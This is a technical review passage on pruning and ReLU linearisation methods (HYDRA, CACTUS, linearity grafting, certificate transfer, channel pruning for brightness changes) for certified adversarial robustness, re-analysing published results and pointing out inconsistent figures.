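Li and colleagues retrained their networks from the initial weights after each of 16 pruning rounds. Two other methods need far less training. HYDRA prunes a network once after certified training and then fine-tunes it. CACTUS changes the certified training so that engineers can later prune the network without retraining it. Both are designed to preserve certified accuracy rather than raise it, though in a few settings the sparse network did slightly better than the dense one.

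### How HYDRA chooses weights

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argued that magnitude pruning was developed for ordinary training and works poorly with robust training. They let the robust loss decide which weights to remove, in four steps:

1. Train the dense network with a robust loss.
2. Give each weight w a score, which starts at √(6/n) · w/w_max. Here n is the number of inputs to each neuron in the layer, and w_max is the layer's largest absolute weight.
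3. Freeze the weights and train the scores with the robust loss. At every step the network uses only the weights with the largest absolute scores in each layer and treats the others as zero.
4. Remove the low-scoring weights for good, and fine-tune the rest from their trained values.

The third step has to evaluate weights that are currently pruned. While a weight w is pruned, the network uses zero in its place. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. Restoring w would change the loss by about g·w, so training raises the absolute value of w's score when g·w is negative. For example, with w = 0.5 and g = −0.2, restoring the weight would lower the loss by about 0.1. This estimate ignores curvature and interactions between weights.

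The starting scores are proportional to the weights, so the search begins with the same selection as magnitude pruning. This starting point proved essential. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 99% sparsity, accuracy under attack was 41.7% with these starting scores, at most 36.8% with random ones, and 34.1% with magnitude pruning. At 90% sparsity, random starting scores did worse than magnitude pruning. The scores need only 20 epochs of training, compared with 100 for the dense network and another 100 for fine-tuning.

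### Certified results with interval-based training

Sehwag and colleagues used CROWN-IBP to train a small convolutional network with 0.21 million weights and a large one with 2.46 million, then certified both with plain interval propagation. The table gives standard and certified accuracy at radius 2/255.

| Data set and network | Dense | 90% sparse, magnitude | 90% sparse, HYDRA | 99% sparse, magnitude | 99% sparse, HYDRA |
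|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 53.3 / 42.0% | 53.5 / 42.4% | 53.5 / 42.9% | 19.8 / 17.3% | 34.6 / 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 58.0 / 45.5% | 58.9 / 46.9% | 59.1 / 47.0% | 42.9 / 34.6% | 47.7 / 39.4% |
| SVHN, small | 59.9 / 40.8% | 59.1 / 40.3% | 60.4 / 40.6% | 19.6 / 19.6% | 19.6 / 19.6% |
| SVHN, large | 68.5 / 47.1% | 69.2 / 48.5% | 68.8 / 48.9% | 50.1 / 38.2% | 56.3 / 42.8% |

At 90% sparsity, HYDRA raised certified accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points in three cases and lowered it by 0.2 points in the fourth. Magnitude pruning was never more than half a point behind. HYDRA had a clear advantage only at 99% sparsity, where every pruned network was much worse than the dense one. The small SVHN network ended at 19.6% in both columns with either method. A network that always predicts "1", the most common digit in the test set, would get the same score in both columns, because no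 perturbation could change its prediction.

HYDRA's advantage was larger with MixTrain, a certified training method based on linear relaxations. At 95% sparsity on SVHN, the large network kept 53.7% certified accuracy with HYDRA but fell to 19.6% with magnitude pruning. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, HYDRA raised the large network's certified accuracy from 47.7% to 49.6% but lowered the small network's from 46.8% to 41.0%.

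The gains at 90% sparsity may come from extra fine-tuning rather than from sparsity. In a separate experiment with CROWN-IBP, Sehwag and colleagues pruned the large CIFAR-10 network to several levels. Certified accuracy rose from 45.5% to 46.1% after they removed only 10% of the weights, and it stayed between 45.9% and 46.1% at every level up to 90%. If sparsity were responsible, removing nine times as many weights should have made some difference. Every pruned network was also fine-tuned for extra epochs, while the dense network was not. The experiment did not include a dense network with the same extra training, so the cause remains uncertain. Certified accuracy at 90% sparsity is also 46.1% in this experiment but 47.0% in the main results, for what appears to be the same network and setting.

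Li and colleagues reran one of these experiments with the published HYDRA code, pruning the large network on SVHN once and then fine-tuning it. The table shows certified accuracy for the original experiment and the rerun.

| Weights left | Original, magnitude | Original, HYDRA | Rerun, magnitude | Rerun, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 48.99% | 48.99% |
| 10% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 49.48% | 48.60% |
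| 5% | 47.2% | 47.6% | 45.56% | 44.18% |
| 1% | 38.2% | 42.8% | 47.47% | 44.14% |

In the rerun, magnitude pruning beat HYDRA at all three sparsities, reversing the original ranking. With 10% of the weights left, magnitude pruning scored half a point above the dense network and HYDRA scored 0.4 points below it. These differences are probably smaller than the variation between training runs, which neither paper reports for this experiment. Magnitude pruning did almost two points better with 1% of the weights than with 5%, and its result at 1% was nine points above the original one. The two sets of results give no good reason to prefer HYDRA at moderate sparsity, and they conflict at extreme sparsity.

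### Randomised smoothing

HYDRA also works with randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier without computing bounds on its neurons. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the network, and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the network's answer on a single image.

If the winning class would receive a share p of the votes over all possible noise, with p above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

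R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean length. A small perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample, and each certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

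Sehwag and colleagues used σ = 0.25, took 10,000 noisy copies per image to estimate p, and allowed an error probability of 0.001. They required R to be at least 110/255, or about 0.43, so p had to be at least 95.8%. About 96.4% of the noisy copies had to agree to establish this at the allowed error probability.

They chose this length to cover all L-infinity perturbations of radius 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each one by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of √3,072 · 2/255, or about 110.85/255. The chosen length is slightly shorter, so it doesn't quite reach the corners of the L-infinity box, but the effect on certified accuracy should be tiny.

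The table shows certified accuracy for two much larger networks than those used with interval bounds.

| Data set and network | Dense | 90% sparse, HYDRA | 99% sparse, magnitude | 99% sparse, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 61.1% | 60.7% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 63.3% | 63.0% | 49.1% | 56.0% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 59.9% | 51.9% | 58.6% |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 62.2% | 62.3% | 45.0% | 59.6% |

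Smoothing uses only the network's answers on noisy images, so a pruned network can gain certified accuracy in this table only by classifying those images more consistently. A gain could not come from more stable ReLUs making verification easier, because smoothing never computes the bounds l and u that make a ReLU stable or unstable. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons that are identical except for their outgoing weights, which are 1 and −1. Their contributions always cancel, so pruning both leaves every vote and every smoothing certificate unchanged. But if the neurons are unstable, pruning them tightens interval bounds and may leave a branch-and-bound verifier with two fewer ReLUs to split.

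In these experiments, 90% sparsity with HYDRA improved on the dense network by at most 0.1 points, while the gains with CROWN-IBP reached 1.8 points. The difference is consistent with the idea that pruning helps mainly by tightening the bounds, but the evidence is weak because the two sets of experiments used different networks and training methods.

Choosing which weights to remove can improve a network's certified accuracy under randomized smoothing. Sehwag and colleagues took an adversarially trained VGG-16, used a smoothing loss to learn HYDRA scores for its weights, and removed half the weights without fine-tuning the rest. The smoothed subnetwork had a certified accuracy of 63.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.1% for a dense network trained for smoothing. They also found a subnetwork with a certified accuracy of 53.0% in a network with ordinary training, whose accuracy under attack at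 radius 8/255 was zero. These results do not show that sparsity alone makes a network more robust, because choosing weights with the smoothing loss was itself a form of training.

### CACTUS

HYDRA produces one sparse network for each chosen sparsity. Xu and Singh designed CACTUS (Compression Aware Certified Training Using network Sets) to train a single set of weights that keeps its certified accuracy at several sparsities, so that a device can switch between them as its available computing power changes.

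Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss averaged over all sparsities, using the best possible selection of weights at each one. Finding that selection is impractical even for a single sparsity. CACTUS therefore averages the loss over a small set of networks, usually just the full network and one pruned copy:

loss = ½ [loss of the full network + loss of the pruned copy].

Each of the two losses is λ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − λ) times the SABR loss, which propagates intervals through a small box around an adversarial example. For every batch of training images, the algorithm

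- draws a sparsity from 25%, 50% and 75%
- makes a pruned copy by setting the weights with the smallest absolute values in the whole network to zero
- computes the loss of both networks
- updates the full set of weights and discards the copy.

The two networks share their weights. If m is 1 for a weight that the copy keeps and 0 for one that it lacks, the gradient for that weight is

½ [gradient from the full network + m · gradient from the copy].

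The large weights are therefore trained to work both with and without the small ones, while the small weights are trained only as part of the full network. Unlike an L1 penalty, the loss does not pull weights directly towards zero. A pruned weight can return because the algorithm chooses which weights to prune again for every batch, and training the full network keeps updating it.

Some details of the training remain unclear. The main text describes choosing among three fixed sparsities, but the appendix describes drawing from the whole range between 25% and 75%. In the published schedule, λ, which multiplies the ordinary loss, rises from 0 to 0.75 after a short warm-up with that loss. This would reduce the role of the certified loss as training proceeds, so the description probably swaps the two weights.

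Training took 416 minutes on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, compared with 296 minutes for SABR alone. Adding more pruned copies made training much slower without a clear benefit. With five copies per batch, it took 1,124 minutes, and certified accuracy at 70% sparsity was 32.51% instead of 32.46%.

### Results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255

Xu and Singh tested a seven-layer convolutional network with two pruning methods that CACTUS had not used in training: local pruning, which works layer by layer, and channel pruning, which removes the channels with the smallest Euclidean norms across the network. They certified the networks with αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, and averaged the results over three training runs. They also rebuilt HYDRA to compare it with pruning with NRS loss, starting from SABR networks in both cases. The table gives standard and certified accuracy.

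| Training and pruning | Dense | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, local pruning | 79.21 / 62.83% | 78.14 / 58.08% | 73.31 / 57.27% |
| SABR, channel pruning | 79.21 / 62.83% | 76.32 / 56.87% | 71.62 / 54.92% |
| CACTUS, local pruning | 78.29 / 61.90% | 79.13 / 63.16% | 79.30 / 64.74% |
| CACTUS, channel pruning | 78.29 / 61.90% | 78.03 / 62.57% | 76.37 / 61.63% |
| SABR, then HYDRA | 72.88 / 61.45% | 73.46 / 62.16% | 76.32 / 61.29% |
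| SABR, then NRS loss | 75.27 / 61.26% | 76.14 / 61.24% | 76.25 / 61.88% |

Local pruning to 70% sparsity lowered a SABR network's certified accuracy by 5.6 points, and channel pruning lowered it by 7.9 points. CACTUS prevented nearly all of this loss. With local pruning, the CACTUS network's certified accuracy rose from 61.90% when dense to 64.74% at 70% sparsity, 1.9 points above the dense SABR network.

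Higher standard accuracy explains little of the 2.8-point rise in certified accuracy from the dense to the sparse CACTUS network. The dense network was certified on 79% of the images it classified correctly, and at that rate, the extra point of standard accuracy would add only 0.8 points. The other 2 points came from the verifier proving robustness for a larger share of the correctly classified images. Xu and Singh report neither accuracy under attack nor the share of images the verifier left undecided, so it is unclear whether the sparse network was more robust or only easier to verify.

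The comparison with the dense CACTUS network also does not show that sparse networks beat dense ones in general. Half of the loss used to train that dense network comes from its pruned copies, so the network is a compromise. The dense SABR network is a fairer benchmark, and the pruned network's lead over it is smaller. If results vary between training runs about as much as at 8/255, where the standard deviation is near one point, the 1.9-point lead is about 2.3 times its standard error. That would be moderate evidence from a single planned comparison, but it is weaker here because this was the best of four pruned CACTUS results.

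HYDRA and NRS loss both had certified accuracy between 61.2% and 62.2% at all three sparsities. At 0% sparsity, HYDRA prunes nothing and just trains the SABR network further, yet standard accuracy was 6.3 points lower than the original network's and certified accuracy was 1.4 points lower. Part of CACTUS's lead over these baselines therefore comes from a problem with the retraining that appears even without pruning.

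The paper describes no retraining of the SABR networks after pruning. Its results therefore show that CACTUS is better than pruning a network that wasn't trained to be pruned, but not that it is better than ordinary pruning with fine-tuning. A useful control would prune the SABR network by magnitude and then fine-tune it with the SABR loss.

### Larger radius and higher sparsity

At radius 8/255, CACTUS had no clear advantage with local pruning. The table gives certified accuracy with the standard deviation over training runs.

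| Sparsity | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.13 ± 0.94% | 34.76 ± 0.89% |
| 50% | 34.52 ± 1.12% | 34.74 ± 0.95% |
| 70% | 31.73 ± 1.24% | 32.46 ± 1.08% |

These figures do not support Xu and Singh's conclusion that the improvements are more than random variation. The lead at 70% sparsity is 0.73 points, with a standard error of about 0.95 points for three runs per method. Standard accuracy supports the conclusion slightly better, at 51.94% for CACTUS and 49.96% for SABR. Sparsity did not help CACTUS here, since its certified accuracy fell by 2.3 points between the dense network and 70% sparsity.

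With channel pruning at 70% sparsity, the lead was much larger, 30.41% against 22.38%. Removing whole channels does more damage to a network that was not trained for it. On MNIST at radius 0.3, 70% local pruning lowered certified accuracy from 93.40% to 80.35% for SABR, but only from 93.21% to 90.26% for CACTUS.

The protection mostly disappears at sparsities above those used in training. At radius 2/255, CACTUS's certified accuracy was 35.23% at 90% sparsity, 29.56% at 95% and 18.45% at 99%. SABR was about three points lower each time. At 8/255, the CACTUS figures were 22.34%, 16.78% and 8.45%, between 2.8 and 3.9 points above SABR. Sehwag and colleagues, who fine-tuned after pruning, lost no certified accuracy at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP. The networks and verifiers differ, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that very sparse networks need retraining.

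### Figures that disagree

Several of the published CACTUS results cannot all be right:

- After pruning, CACTUS's standard accuracy on MNIST is the same to the hundredth of a point at radii 0.1 and 0.3 in all four combinations of pruning method and sparsity, although each radius requires its own trained network.
- For SABR on MNIST at radius 0.1 with 70% channel pruning, certified accuracy (95.73%) is higher than standard accuracy (94.85%), which is impossible.
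- In a comparison of different numbers of pruned copies, the SABR results are shifted by one sparsity level. The figures for the dense network are those that the main results give for 50% sparsity, and the figures for 50% are those given for 70%. This turns CACTUS's small deficit in the dense case into a small lead.
- A standard accuracy of 32.45% and a certified accuracy of 18.67% appear together twice, once for a 90% sparse SABR network on CIFAR-10 and once for a dense one on Tiny-ImageNet.
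- At sparsities of 90% and above, CACTUS leads SABR in certified accuracy by exactly 2.78 points in four of six comparisons.

The last two coincidences are a reason to give the high-sparsity results little weight. None of these problems directly affects the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, but they make an independent rerun more important.

### Carrying a certificate over to the original network

A certificate normally covers only the network that the verifier analysed. But if pruning changes a network's scores only slightly, a proof for the sparse version can also cover the dense one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose this for verification on Ising machines in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, though the argument does not depend on the hardware. Ising machines search for the best setting of many two-valued variables, and the number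 of variables they can hold limits the size of the network they can verify.

Let f be the original network and g the pruned one. Suppose that every class score, or logit, differs by at most τ between them, for every image in the box. For the correct class y and another class k, f_y is at least g_y − τ and f_k is at most g_k + τ. Therefore

f_y − f_k ≥ (g_y − g_k) − 2τ.

If a verifier proves that the pruned network's margin stays above 2τ throughout the box, the original network's margin stays above zero, so the original is robust too. The factor of 2 is needed because pruning may have raised the correct score and lowered the other, each by up to τ. Likewise, if some image in the box gives the pruned network a margin below −2τ, the original misclassifies that image and so is not robust.

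The remaining task is to find τ. Removing weights from a layer changes each neuron's input by at most the sum of the absolute removed weights times the largest incoming value. A ReLU never enlarges such a difference, and each later layer multiplies it by at most its largest sum of absolute incoming weights. Adding up the contributions of all L layers gives

τ = Σₗ ‖ΔWₗ‖ · Hₗ₋₁ · ‖W′ₗ₊₁‖ · … · ‖W′_L‖.

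Here ΔWₗ holds the weights removed from layer l, W′ₗ holds the weights that remain, and ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any neuron. Hₗ₋₁ is an upper bound on the absolute values entering layer l in the original dense network, and one pass of interval propagation through that network is enough to compute it.

For example, let both inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1, and let the original network be

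- a = max(0, x₁ + 0.05x₂)
- b = max(0, x₂ − 0.05x₁)
- score of the correct class = 2a + 0.1b
- score of the other class = b + 0.1a

Pruning the four small weights leaves a = x₁ and b = x₂ in this box, so the margin is 2x₁ − x₂, with a minimum of 0.7. The first layer adds 0.05 · 1.1 · 2 = 0.11 to τ. The second layer adds 0.1 · 1.155 = 0.1155, since its incoming values are at most 1.155. This gives τ = 0.2255 and 2τ = 0.451. Since 0.7 is larger than 2τ, the certificate also holds for the original network and guarantees it a margin of at least 0.249, compared with a true minimum of 0.865.

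If the four small weights were twice as large, τ would be 0.462 and 2τ would be 0.924. The pruned network would not change, but its minimum margin of 0.7 would be less than 2τ, so its certificate would no longer prove that the original is robust. The original would still be robust, with a minimum margin of 1.01.

In realistic networks, τ can easily become too large. The formula multiplies the norms of all later layers, so τ can grow quickly with depth. If six later layers each have a norm of 5, an error in the first layer can grow by a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625. Removing weights with a total absolute value of only 0.001 at one neuron, with inputs up to 1, could then add 15.6 to τ. Width can also increase τ. In the MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues, each neuron in the fully connected layer has 1,568 incoming weights, so removing only those with absolute values below 0.001 could change a neuron's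 input by up to about 1.6 times the largest incoming value.

High sparsity makes a margin above 2τ even harder to reach. In the earlier example of a neuron with ten weights of absolute values 1 to 10, pruning the smallest seven removes a total absolute weight of 28 and leaves 27. If this happens in the last layer, that layer's contribution to τ is about as large as the highest score the pruned network can produce, so a margin above 2τ is practically impossible.

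Fine-tuning makes the method harder to apply, because ΔW must then include every change to the remaining weights as well as the removed ones. The method is therefore poorly suited to HYDRA or rewinding. It suits networks whose remaining weights stay the same after pruning, such as those trained with CACTUS, and networks in which an L1 penalty has left many weights close to zero. The inequality also holds with f and g exchanged, so a proof that the dense network's margin exceeds 2τ would also cover a pruned copy, which would be more useful for CACTUS. Li, Liu and colleagues report no experiment on certificate transfer, so it is unknown how often τ is small enough in practice.

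A tighter method would bound the change in the margin directly instead of allowing for the worst change in each score. In the example, the original margin exceeds the pruned one by 0.195x₂ − 0.055x₁, which is at least 0.115 everywhere in the box, so the certificate carries over to the original network without loss. In a deep network, however, a verifier would have to analyse both networks together to find such a bound, and would lose much of the computation saved by verifying only the smaller one.

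## Removing or linearising neurons instead of weights

Pruning weights can help a verifier by making ReLUs stable or disconnecting them. Changing the neurons directly while keeping the weights dense tests whether the zero weights themselves matter. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this by replacing up to 80% of the ReLUs in adversarially trained networks with linear functions.

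### How linearity grafting works

Chen and colleagues argue that non-linearity makes verification hard, and that sparse weights don't necessarily make ReLUs stable, especially in convolutional networks. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network adversarially for 200 epochs with a single-step attack and GradAlign.
2. Count the images on which each ReLU is unstable, rank all ReLUs by this count, and scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. This gives an instability score r_u.
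3. Rank the ReLUs in the same way by the size of the gradient at their outputs, which estimates how much each one matters. This gives a significance score r_s.
4. Select the ReLUs with the highest γ · r_u − r_s. The factor γ falls from 2 to 0 during selection, so the first choices depend mainly on instability and the last only on low significance.
5. Replace each selected ReLU with a line d = αs + β, where s is its input and d its output, and fine-tune the whole network adversarially for 100 epochs. Every line has its own learned slope α and intercept β.

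A linear neuron needs no relaxation or branching, for any image or radius. Neuron pruning is the special case in which α and β are fixed at zero. Xiao and colleagues' ReLU pruning also fits this scheme, with slopes of 0 or 1.

Grafting changes the function the network computes. In the two-neuron example, let s = x₁ + x₂ and replace the ReLU of b, whose input is −s, with a line of slope 1/2. Then b = −s/2, and the margin becomes

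5 − max(0, s) + s/2 = 5 − |s|/2.

At radius 2 the lowest margin rises from 1 to 3, and the true limit on the radius rises from 2.5 to 5. Here grafting makes the network both more robust and easier to verify, but in other networks it can do the opposite. Replacing the ReLU of a in the same way gives a margin of 5 for every input, which is trivial to certify but means the network can no longer distinguish between inputs.

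### Certified accuracy after grafting

Chen and colleagues ran αβ-CROWN on the first 1,000 test images with a limit of 300 seconds each. The table compares dense networks, networks with half their ReLUs grafted, and the best of three methods that prune half the neurons without considering their stability. The radius is 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 elsewhere.

| Network and data set | Certified, dense | Certified, best neuron pruning | Certified, grafted | Attack accuracy, dense / grafted | Standard accuracy, dense / grafted | Unstable ReLUs, dense / grafted |
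|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, MNIST | 0.10% | 12.70% | 82.30% | 97.14 / 92.73% | 99.29 / 98.68% | 31.27 / 5.85% |
| ConvBig, SVHN | 16.70% | 26.60% | 57.80% | 75.74 / 63.90% | 89.71 / 78.75% | 10.78 / 3.11% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 37.40% | 47.30% | 50.40% | 62.23 / 58.76% | 79.95 / 74.08% | 15.85 / 5.36% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | 0.80% | 21.70% | 38.10% | 60.14 / 46.12% | 76.69 / 60.13% | 19.94 / 6.03% |
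| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 1.30% | 25.80% | 39.12% | 68.10 / 47.73% | 84.90 / 62.23% | 17.75 / 4.32% |
| ConvHuge, CIFAR-10 | out of memory | 2.00% | 28.30% | 73.57 / 49.37% | 90.68 / 62.62% | unknown / 4.41% |

Accuracy under attack fell by 3.5 to 24.2 points in all six networks, while certified accuracy rose. Certified accuracy therefore rose because the networks were easier to verify, and most of the grafted networks were probably less robust than the dense ones.

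Verification time usually fell as well, for example from 262 to 40 seconds per image on MNIST and from 128 to 39 seconds for CNN-B. These averages leave out images that the network misclassified or on which the attack succeeded. For ResNet-4B the time hardly changed, at 46 and 43 seconds, because the dense network's bounds were so loose that the verifier gave up early on some images, which kept the average time low even though the network was hard to verify.

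ConvHuge has 17.2 million weights, and the verifier could not load the dense version into 48 GB of GPU memory. The network still did not fit with 30% of its ReLUs grafted. With 80% grafted, only 0.17% of the ReLUs were unstable, verification took 4 seconds per image, and certified accuracy reached 32.30%. The paper's introduction gives the radius for this result as 8/255, but its results table gives 2/255.

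Grafting made ConvHuge possible to verify, but its standard accuracy fell to 40.80% and its attack accuracy to 33.43%. The much smaller CNN-B had a certified accuracy of 37.40% without grafting, so it was almost certainly more robust than the grafted ConvHuge. CNN-B's standard accuracy was also nearly twice as high.

### Are zero weights needed?

In one version of the ConvBig experiment on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues froze the weights after grafting and trained only the slopes and intercepts. Certified accuracy still rose from 1.30% to 36.20%, compared with 39.12% when they also trained the weights. This is the clearest evidence that a large gain in certified accuracy does not require sparse weights.

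However, the experiment does not completely separate the effect of linearising neurons from that of shrinking weights. Most of the learned slopes were between 0.1 and 0.3. A line with slope 0.2 reduces its input's range to a fifth, much as smaller outgoing weights would. Grafting can therefore narrow intervals in later layers as well as remove unstable ReLUs.

For CNN-B, Chen and colleagues also pruned neurons by fixing the lines at zero, using the same selection rule. This raised certified accuracy from 37.40% to 48.40%, while learned lines raised it to 50.40%, so removing the ReLUs accounts for 11 of the 13 points. If the two networks' results differ on 10% of the 1,000 images, the standard error of the 2-point difference is about one point.

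The choice of neurons mattered more. Pruning by the gradient score alone gave 42.50% certified accuracy, about six points less than the rule that also uses instability, although standard accuracy was higher (79.05% against 73.19%). In ConvBig on CIFAR-10, the same number of learned lines gave 2.10% certified accuracy when placed by low significance alone and 38.70% when placed by instability alone.

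Another experiment added weight sparsity to a CNN-B network with half its ReLUs grafted. The last column is the difference between attack and certified accuracy.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting | 5.36% | 50.40% | 58.76% | 8.4 points |
| + L1 penalty | 5.83% | 51.90% | 61.10% | 9.2 points |
| + small-weight pruning | 5.88% | 52.50% | 60.85% | 8.4 points |
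| + RS loss | 5.71% | 51.90% | 60.77% | 8.9 points |
| + all three | 5.73% | 52.55% | 61.08% | 8.5 points |

The L1 penalty raised certified accuracy by 1.5 points and small-weight pruning raised it by 2.1, but the share of unstable ReLUs also rose slightly. Attack accuracy rose by just over two points in both cases, so the gap between attack and certified accuracy did not narrow. This suggests that sparsity helped here by improving the network rather than by making it easier to verify. The effect is small enough that variation between training runs could explain it.

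### Choosing neurons by their effect on the next layer

Counting the images on which a ReLU is unstable ignores how much slack it adds. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* uses a score that also reflects the width of the interval and the outgoing weights. For neuron j it is the largest value of

|w_jk| · (u_j − l_j)

over a sample of training images and over the neurons k already selected in the next layer. Selection therefore runs backwards from the last hidden layer, where it depends only on instability. In each earlier layer, the method first takes the 15% of neurons with the highest scores from among the 80% that are most often unstable. It then fills the remaining places by instability.

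The table compares this selection with a rerun of the original grafting method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, without L1 penalties or weight pruning.

| Network | Certified, original / new | Attack accuracy, original / new | Unstable ReLUs, original / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 48.10 / 51.60% | 57.40 / 57.17% | 5.44 / 5.08% |
| ConvBig | 35.30 / 46.20% | 61.52 / 58.33% | 5.99 / 5.57% |
| ConvHuge | 9.40 / 32.30% | 62.17 / 62.62% | 9.21 / 8.80% |

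For ConvHuge, certified accuracy more than tripled while attack accuracy and the share of unstable ReLUs barely changed. Certified accuracy can therefore depend far more on which ReLUs remain unstable than on how many do. The rerun's certified accuracy of 9.40% is well below the 28.30% that *Linearity Grafting* reports, but its standard accuracy is 16 points higher, so the two runs traded off standard and certified accuracy differently. The new method had higher standard and certified accuracy than either run.

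It is less clear that the score itself causes the improvement. In CNN-B, grafting the highest-scoring neurons gave 52.0% certified accuracy and grafting the lowest-scoring ones gave 51.7%, a difference of three images. Other changes, such as selecting neurons separately in each layer, may matter more.

The method can also use the slope loss, which acts on the slope of the triangle's upper edge. A comparison of four ConvBig networks separates the effect of this loss from that of the selection. All four were trained with an L1 penalty and had 30% of their weights pruned.

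| Selection and loss | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, RS loss | 77.04% | 41.30% | 6.73% |
| Original, slope loss | 75.37% | 45.40% | 4.60% |
| New, RS loss | 71.55% | 49.70% | 5.83% |
| New, slope loss | 69.14% | 50.60% | 2.94% |

The new selection added between 5.2 and 8.4 points of certified accuracy, and the slope loss added between 0.9 and 4.1. The network with the new selection and RS loss had more unstable ReLUs than the one with the original selection and slope loss, but its certified accuracy was 4.3 points higher.

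The slope loss is meant to push slopes towards 0 or 1, the values for inactive and active ReLUs. But the published formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − slope)²), rises steadily from about 0.04 at slope 0 to 1 at slope 1, so it favours only inactive neurons. The loss also applies to the grafted lines, so if the code follows the formula, it pushes their slopes towards 0, which amounts to pruning.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, the new method with slope loss left only 0.25% of the ReLUs unstable, compared with 5.05% for the original method with RS loss. But the resulting network was clearly less robust, with an attack accuracy of 86.65%, compared with a certified accuracy of 95.30% for the original method.

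Comparisons with certified training also show the limits of counting unstable ReLUs. The table gives results for CNN-B on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP combines an adversarial loss with an interval loss, and CTBench is a library of certified training methods.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% | 1.45% |
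| New grafting method, no slope loss | 73.16% | 57.17% | 51.60% | 5.08% |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52% | 62.01% | 57.00% | 7.43% |
| CTBench | 70.99% | 61.06% | 58.30% | 5.71% |

The network with the fewest unstable ReLUs had the lowest certified accuracy, and the two with the highest certified accuracy had more unstable ReLUs than the grafted network. They did better because they withstood more attacks. Grafting's advantage was its training time of 39 minutes, compared with about 184 minutes for MTL-IBP and CTBench.

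The theory behind the method has a gap in the lemma that replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 never raises the network's local Lipschitz constant, its greatest sensitivity to changes within the box. The proof compares the widths of computed output ranges, not the true constants. If two ReLUs with the same input s have outgoing weights 1 and −1, they cancel and the true constant is zero. Replacing the second ReLU with s/2 leaves max(0, s) − s/2 = |s|/2, which varies with the input.

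### Pruning channels for changes in brightness and contrast

*Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a different task, locating 24 keypoints on an image of an aircraft. A certificate guarantees that no predicted keypoint moves by more than one pixel when the brightness or contrast changes within a set range.

A uniform brightness change has one degree of freedom, whereas an L-infinity perturbation can alter every pixel independently. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) covers a brightness range by taking the darkest and brightest versions of an image as corners and verifying everything between them. The case for sparse weights is weaker for brightness changes because positive and negative weights can cancel. If all pixels shift by the same amount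 t, the weighted sum in a first-layer neuron changes by t · Σwⱼ. If the neuron's weights are 1 and −1, the shift has no effect on this sum, but it does once either weight is pruned.

Hu and colleagues compare each neuron's value on the original image with its values on randomly altered copies. The bias is the absolute difference between the average altered value and the original one. The smoothness score is the variance of the altered values plus the squared bias. Leaving out a small constant and a factor for layer width, they combine the two as

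score = (variance + bias²)/bias².

They compute this for whole channels and describe pruning those with the most unstable neurons, in small steps during training.

The ratio is a questionable measure of instability because it ignores the size of the change. A neuron with bias 0.1 and variance 1 scores 101, while one with bias 10 and variance 100 scores 2, although the second reacts far more strongly. The description is also inconsistent, because the text describes removing the unstable channels while the pseudocode keeps those that score at or above the threshold.

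The training loss penalises both measures and adds a Wasserstein term, which pulls the network's distribution of channel scores towards a target distribution so that a few channels stand out. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement of mass needed to turn one distribution into another. The target puts equal mass on the channels with the highest scores, up to the planned pruning share, and none on the rest.

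If every neuron's bias and variance stay within the limits given by Hu and colleagues' theorem, a randomly chosen change leaves the keypoints within tolerance with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.01, up to 1% of the brightness range could still break the prediction, and a certificate must rule out all such cases. Letting α approach zero, as they suggest, would force every neuron's variance to zero. The theorem therefore motivates the pruning rule, but the certificates in the experiments come from a separate verifier, ModelVerification.jl. The paper gives neither the verifier's settings nor a time limit.

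The table shows the share of test images certified for a seven-layer convolutional network. Brightness changes are in steps out of 255.

| Channels pruned | Selection | Brightness ±2 | Brightness ±5 | Contrast ±0.01 | Contrast ±0.02 | Contrast ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 98.05% | 94.80% | 98.70% | 98.70% | 95.45% |
| 10% | random | 95.45% | 90.25% | 98.05% | 93.50% | 80.51% |
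| 10% | by score | 97.40% | 92.85% | 98.05% | 95.45% | 89.61% |
| 20% | random | 98.05% | 91.55% | 98.05% | 96.10% | 92.85% |
| 20% | by score | 98.70% | 94.80% | 99.35% | 97.40% | 96.75% |
| 30% | random | 95.45% | 92.20% | 96.75% | 95.45% | 93.50% |
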